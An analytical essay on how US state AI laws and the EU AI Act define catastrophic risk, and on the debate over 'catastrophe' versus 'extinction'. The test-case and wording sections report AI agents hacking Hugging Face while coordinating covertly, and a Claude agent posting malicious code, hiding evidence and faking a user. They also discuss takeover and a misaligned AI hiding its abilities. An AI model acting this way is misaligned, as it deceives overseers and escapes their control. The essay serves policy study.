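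The law excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (the broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models). It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The first exclusion fits the advice of the expert group that Newsom convened after his veto. The group told policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger that models add to what search engines and other earlier technologies already made possible.

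SB 53 contains a second, slightly wider definition of catastrophic risk. In its whistleblower protections, the term covers foundation models of any size, so an employee of a frontier developer could raise a concern about a model too small to trigger the law's other duties.

### What a catastrophic risk triggers

Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a frontier framework. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. About every three months, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. Frontier developers of any size may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

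California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the 2025 version.

Neither law sets a maximum permitted risk. Suppose a company honestly estimated that its new model had a 10 percent chance of contributing to a catastrophe. Under SB 53 as written, the company could publish that estimate and release the model if its own framework allowed the release. The earlier SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the original RAISE Act contained a similar ban.

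The casualty figure mattered more in the original RAISE Act because, under the ban, the threshold of 100 casualties helped determine which models a company could legally deploy. The threshold of 50 in the current laws mainly determines which risks a company has to write about.

### Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents

California and New York distinguish catastrophic risks, which might happen, from "critical safety incidents", which are events that developers must report. There are four kinds of incident. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The second and third are loss of control over a model and unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), if either causes even a single death or bodily injury. The fourth requires no injury and occurs when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way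 that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The deception doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

A developer may therefore have to report an incident that hurts one person or nobody. California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. Both states require developers to warn the appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

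### Four test cases

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. On a plain reading, this was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and probably an evasion of control as well. If, as seems to be the case, nobody was hurt and the damage stayed below $1 billion, the break-in was not a catastrophe under the statutes. It could still be evidence of a catastrophic risk, because the same behaviour against a hospital or a power grid might have done far more harm.

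It is less clear whether the break-in was a critical safety incident. Without an injury, it would have to qualify as deception of the developer. OpenAI might argue that it doesn't, because the agents were in an evaluation. A regulator could answer that a test of hacking skill is not designed to elicit secret coordination against the company running it. The original RAISE Act would have fitted the case better, since its reportable incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" when this demonstrated an increased risk of critical harm.

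The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026 presents the opposite problem, because the loss was probably large enough but the AI's part in it may not meet the definition. Hackers took about $6.3 billion, and the FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record (2026) reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. Cryptocurrency is presumably intangible property, so the loss was more than six times the statutory threshold. Binance's investigation, which Futurism reported in November, described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The theft would qualify only if the tool ran on a frontier model, the model materially contributed, and it did one of the three things the definition lists. If the hackers directed the model throughout, it did not act without human oversight. It also seems more natural to say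 that the hackers took control of the model than that it evaded its user's control, though one could argue the latter.

Harms spread over many chatbot users are the hardest to bring within the definition. If a chatbot encouraged self-harm in thousands of separate conversations and 200 people died over a year, the total would be four times the threshold, but each death would look like a separate incident. A lawyer might argue that the release of a faulty update was the single incident. That argument would have been easier to make when the draft still included a "course of conduct". Even if it succeeded, encouraging self-harm is not clearly one of the three listed kinds of conduct. The 2025 RAISE Act did not require a single incident and covered a wider range of crimes, so it might have reached some of these deaths.

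Human extinction would qualify if, for example, a model gave expert help with a pathogen that killed everyone. It would then be in the same legal class as an incident with 51 serious injuries. The statute has no higher tier, extra duty or larger fine for extinction, although developers may create their own tiers in their frameworks. A slow path to extinction, such as Critch and Russell's scenario of automated companies, might not qualify, because it involves no single incident.

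### The European alternative

The EU AI Act would treat the chatbot case differently. It uses the term "systemic risk" for risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models and significantly affect the EU market. The effect can come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must be able to spread at scale, but it need not come from a single incident. The Act also sets no minimum death toll or financial loss, so damage to fundamental rights could count even if nobody were injured.

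The EU uses numerical thresholds to identify models instead of harms. The Assembly committee, quoting Newsom's expert group, gives the default criterion as 10^25 operations of training computation, a tenth of the American states' figure. Regulators can also consider other measures, including whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. This approach makes the European term better suited to widespread, gradual harm, but leaves developers less certain which outcomes are serious enough to count.

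### Comparing the scales

Bostrom and Cirkovic's figure of 10 million deaths is 200,000 times the statutory 50 casualties, but their alternative of $10 trillion in losses is only 10,000 times the statutory $1 billion. The ratios differ because the state figures work out at $20 million per casualty, and Bostrom and Cirkovic's at $1 million per death, though neither pair was necessarily meant as an exchange rate. Bostrom and Cirkovic considered an earthquake with 10,000 deaths too small to be a global catastrophe, but that is 200 times the number of casualties that now counts as catastrophic under California and New York law.

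A threshold for single incidents also measures something different from the total harm that a model can be expected to cause. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate the second quantity for cybercrime. For each type of attack, they multiply three numbers:

expected annual harm = attacks per year × chance that an attack succeeds × harm per successful attack

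They then subtract the harm that would occur without AI and add up the results. Their central estimate is that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. That is almost 68 times the $1 billion threshold, but it doesn't mean that any single incident would cross it. About 73 percent of the total comes from phishing, business email fraud and common malware, where individual losses are small. A million attempted frauds with a 10 percent success rate and an average loss of $50,000 would cost $5 billion, even if none of them counted as a catastrophe under these laws.

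Conversely, a 1 percent annual chance of a $20 billion cyberattack has an expected cost of only $200 million a year, but the attack would be 20 times California's damage threshold.

Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs as illustrative, and they chose many of the values themselves. Their result is proportional to an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that interval, the added harm would range from about $14 billion to $136 billion. The calculation also leaves out any benefit from AI used in defence. It shows the difference between the two measures much more reliably than it predicts the harm a particular model would cause.

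### Too weak or too broad

Critics who consider the laws too weak can point out that developers choose their own capability thresholds and face only small fines for ignoring them. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any large frontier developer. The law firm Akerman adds that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a company follows its framework. California's legislators had planned independent audits from 2030 but removed them to satisfy opponents. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic favoured disclosure requirements over the prescriptive technical rules of SB 1047. It also argued that the law keeps competition from eroding safety programmes. That is a good reason to make the frameworks binding, but it doesn't address the lack of verification, which Illinois has tried to remedy with audits.

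The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations had the opposite worry. They objected to fines of up to $1 million for what might be paperwork errors, and to whistleblower rules that they considered subjective. Defenders can reply that the size of the fine depends on the severity of the violation, and that the law excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith. The groups also made a more modest request for at least 60 days to correct mistakes, which legislators did not grant.

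The same groups also thought the law was too narrow in one respect, because a small company could build a dangerous model and escape the main duties. Newsom's expert group had raised a similar concern, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. Legislators partly addressed this concern by requiring every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to publish basic information about its models and report critical safety incidents. They acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

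From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The review does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk", so nobody has a standing duty to reconsider its thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

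## Has "catastrophic" replaced "extinction"?

Some people who work on AI safety see the vocabulary of SB 53 and the company frameworks as a retreat. In May 2023 the heads of three leading AI companies signed a sentence about the risk of extinction, and by 2025 legislators and companies were mostly writing about catastrophe. The evidence that one word replaced the other is limited to a few cases, mostly among funders and companies, where people who used to write "extinction" or "existential" now write "catastrophic". State legislators had not used the earlier terms, and several of the bluntest public warnings date from 2025 and 2026.

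### Laws and institutions

Neither "extinction" nor "existential" appears in SB 53. Its definition of catastrophic risk comes closest in the item on models that evade the control of their developer or user. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, also did not define "critical harm" by reference to extinction. Congress did use the word in 2022, when it defined existential risk as the potential for human extinction. The states had a practical reason to set a lower threshold, because reporting deadlines and fines only work if the regulator and the company survive the disaster.

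The clearest change of vocabulary came from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, then the movement's largest funder, renamed its longtermism portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks". Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, so the change removed a reference to a moral theory rather than the word "extinction". In the scholars' usage, the new term still covers existential risk. It also suits donors who fear a disaster for people alive today but have no firm opinion about future generations.

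Companies moved in opposite directions. OpenAI removed existential risk from its definition in 2025, while Anthropic's policy of July 2026 gives existential threats as an example of what "catastrophic" means.

The closing statement of the AI Action Summit, held in Paris in February 2025, mentions neither catastrophe nor extinction. The French hosts built the agenda around public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. The summit is good evidence that governments had lost interest in the gravest risks, but not that they preferred a milder term than "extinction" for them.

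Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This change set aside social harms, so the new name is weak evidence that the government was retreating from work on catastrophe or extinction.

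### Warnings since 2025

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about AI for over two decades, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book became an instant bestseller and a congressman held up a copy in the House, according to an anniversary post with the same title by Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026). A month after the book came out, the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, launched a petition to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The petition lists human extinction among the dangers.

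A year later the warnings were coming from inside the companies. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at the company, agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent. Smith (2026) reproduced both posts in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. By then, Coxon's resignation announcement had 170 million views. In *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, published in *Fortune*, Hyams (2026) repeated Coxon's warning to argue that the United States and China should make AI safety a shared priority.

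In October Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. *Fortune*'s headline replaced "existential" with the narrower "extinction". The company also warned that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies selling shares have a legal incentive to disclose every serious risk they can think of, so the prospectus doesn't show how likely Anthropic considers such an outcome.

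On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") under the byline Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). The essay states that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and that this could even threaten human survival. This warning ends a list that begins with deepfakes and moves on to autonomous weapons and attacks on water and power systems. The list doesn't use a word for "catastrophic". The journal's website, 求是网 (2026), ran the passage again on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战*.

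According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. jacquesthibs cautions that some readers may take the language as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the essay does not call for slower development. One sentence in a long essay about international governance is also weak evidence of what Beijing intends.

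Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI models on human feedback and had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave that month's Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He told the audience there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He put the risk for the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Geoffrey Hinton said at the lectures that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

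Christiano's prediction was about AI takeover rather than extinction. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" as humans do today, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen facing the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or soon afterwards. By most definitions, a permanent takeover would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. Under SB 53, however, a bloodless takeover might not count as a catastrophe, because it might never reach the law's threshold for casualties or property damage.

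### The argument over the word

In 2025 people working on AI safety argued online about which word they should use. Those who preferred "catastrophe" said outsiders found it much more plausible. They also said it let them make the case for safety work without first winning a debate about whether AI could kill literally everyone, and that it avoided the frequent confusion between "existential" and "extinction". They conceded that the word might lead listeners to underestimate the danger.

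Their opponents thought the word hid what was at stake. They argued that a bank losing $500 million is a catastrophe in the ordinary sense but has almost nothing in common with the end of humanity. The example is less effective against the formal definitions. A $500 million loss is half the damage threshold in California and New York, and Bostrom and Cirkovic excluded even disasters costing $10 billion. However, the loss would have met the damage figure in SB 1047 if it came from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The objection also applies to the current California and New York laws if the loss is just over $1 billion. Adding "global" to the term would exclude the bank but leave disputes about cases such as COVID-19.

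Defenders of "catastrophe" also argued that an AI unable to cause even a loss of that size probably could not cause an existential catastrophe. This is hard to fault as a claim about ability. A system that cannot rob a bank, for example, presumably cannot overpower every government. Tests for smaller catastrophes can therefore give early warning of larger ones.

The reply was that a misaligned AI might wait. If it expected people to shut it down after a minor attack, it would have a reason to behave well until it could win outright. Outsiders who see that a system has caused no catastrophe may not be able to tell whether it is unable to cause one or is waiting.

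A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a system is dangerous, that a dangerous system would reveal itself through some smaller incident with probability *r*, and that a safe system never causes one. After a period without incidents, the chance that the system is dangerous is:

0.1 × (1 − *r*) / [0.1 × (1 − *r*) + 0.9]

If *r* is 90 percent, the clean record cuts the risk from 10 percent to about 1 percent. If the system is patient and *r* is 10 percent, the risk falls only to about 9 percent.

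Some AI agents have acted without waiting, and Field recounts an example from Christiano's lecture. During an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code. When a human maintainer obstructed it, the agent hid the evidence and created a fake user to argue that the code was reasonable. This supports the view that smaller incidents can come first, but known incidents are necessarily ones that people detected. Testing what a model can do, instead of waiting to see what it does, partly addresses this problem. It works less well if models can hide their abilities, and Nolan reports that Anthropic expects its measurements of alignment may become less reliable as models get better at concealing their objectives.

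The argument from ability also leaves out one path to extinction. In Critch and Russell's scenario of automated companies, the harm builds up through ordinary commerce, so no system needs to be capable of a dramatic attack.

One complaint in the 2025 debate was that Anthropic wrote only of catastrophe and never of extinction or disempowerment. The 2026 policy and the prospectus have weakened that complaint. In 2026 Rob Bensinger, who has worked at MIRI for 13 years, made a broader criticism, which those documents do not resolve. He argued that critics should judge a company by its average statement, weighted by how prominently the company displays it, and not by the most alarming sentence somebody can find. He thought that Anthropic's public messages, judged this way, sounded like business as usual even though the company believed it might be endangering everyone. He also objected to vague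 phrases such as "things go really, really badly", because few people outside the field would know what they meant. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given that outcome a 25 percent chance.

Coxon's account supports Bensinger on one point. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. He is only one former employee, but he had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

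### Does talk of extinction serve the industry?

AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, has made the opposite accusation. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts AI companies with the tobacco industry, which fought regulation by casting doubt on evidence of harm. He argues that AI executives draw attention to speculative future dangers to make present ones, such as discrimination and deepfakes, look small and to make their companies seem the only ones able to control the technology. In September 2023, he says, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated that year's sentence about extinction and praised voluntary rules seconds later. He adds that she later pushed to weaken the AI Act.

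The order of events doesn't show that the talk of extinction caused the weaker rules. Kayser-Bril doubts that executives agreed on a plan and thinks it more likely that they noticed how well the story worked. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) explains part of the pattern more simply, arguing that ChatGPT increased both investment in AI and worry about it. But it accepts that executives who resist regulation and offer self-regulation instead could distract from current harms. Coxon and Hubinger also fit the theory poorly, since one gave up his job and the other said publicly that his employer had no plan for aligning superintelligence.

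Researchers can more easily test whether such warnings distract the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group read none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much impact they would have. If warnings of extinction distract people, those who read them should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does.

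| Effect of existential-risk headlines on ratings of | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one result suggests distraction. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the large number of hypotheses (*p* = 0.051), and it did not recur in the larger third study. Participants in every group of that third study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. Still, the title is stronger than the evidence supports.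 Hoes and Gilardi repeat its unqualified claim in their introduction and discussion, but when reporting their results they claim only to have found no consistent evidence of distraction.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines, whereas Kayser-Bril is concerned with politicians. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction, noting that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes and Gilardi also use "existential" and "catastrophic" almost interchangeably, so their results cannot show whether people react differently to the two words.

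### Which messages move people to act

"Extinction" may not persuade anyone to act, which gives campaigners a separate reason to avoid the word. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

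Jobs came first and children second, while existential risk had the lowest average score. In the full results, existential risk was worst or second-worst in most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the abstract overstates the finding when it calls it the worst-performing theme "across all demographics". The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* repeats that phrase in its summary. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, the theme closest to the statutory idea of catastrophic risk, scored modestly better than existential risk. Each theme had only three messages, so one poor message can distort its result, as happened with mental health.

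The researchers had an interest in the outcome. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and Blue State, and they say they want to mobilise the public to demand regulation. They also believe the existential risk is real. They plan to use worries about jobs and children to build support for measures such as independent audits and safety testing, which could also reduce the larger dangers. They acknowledge that such a campaign might achieve only minor measures, such as age limits for chatbots.

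Their method ranks messages against each other, so the message in last place was less compelling than the others but may still have had an effect. It also relies on what people say would move them, and nobody in the study had to sign anything. Most importantly, it measures how well a message mobilises people, not whether the message is true. Residents might be readier to sign a petition about a dangerous road junction than one about a pandemic, but an epidemiologist couldn't use that to estimate the chance of a pandemic.
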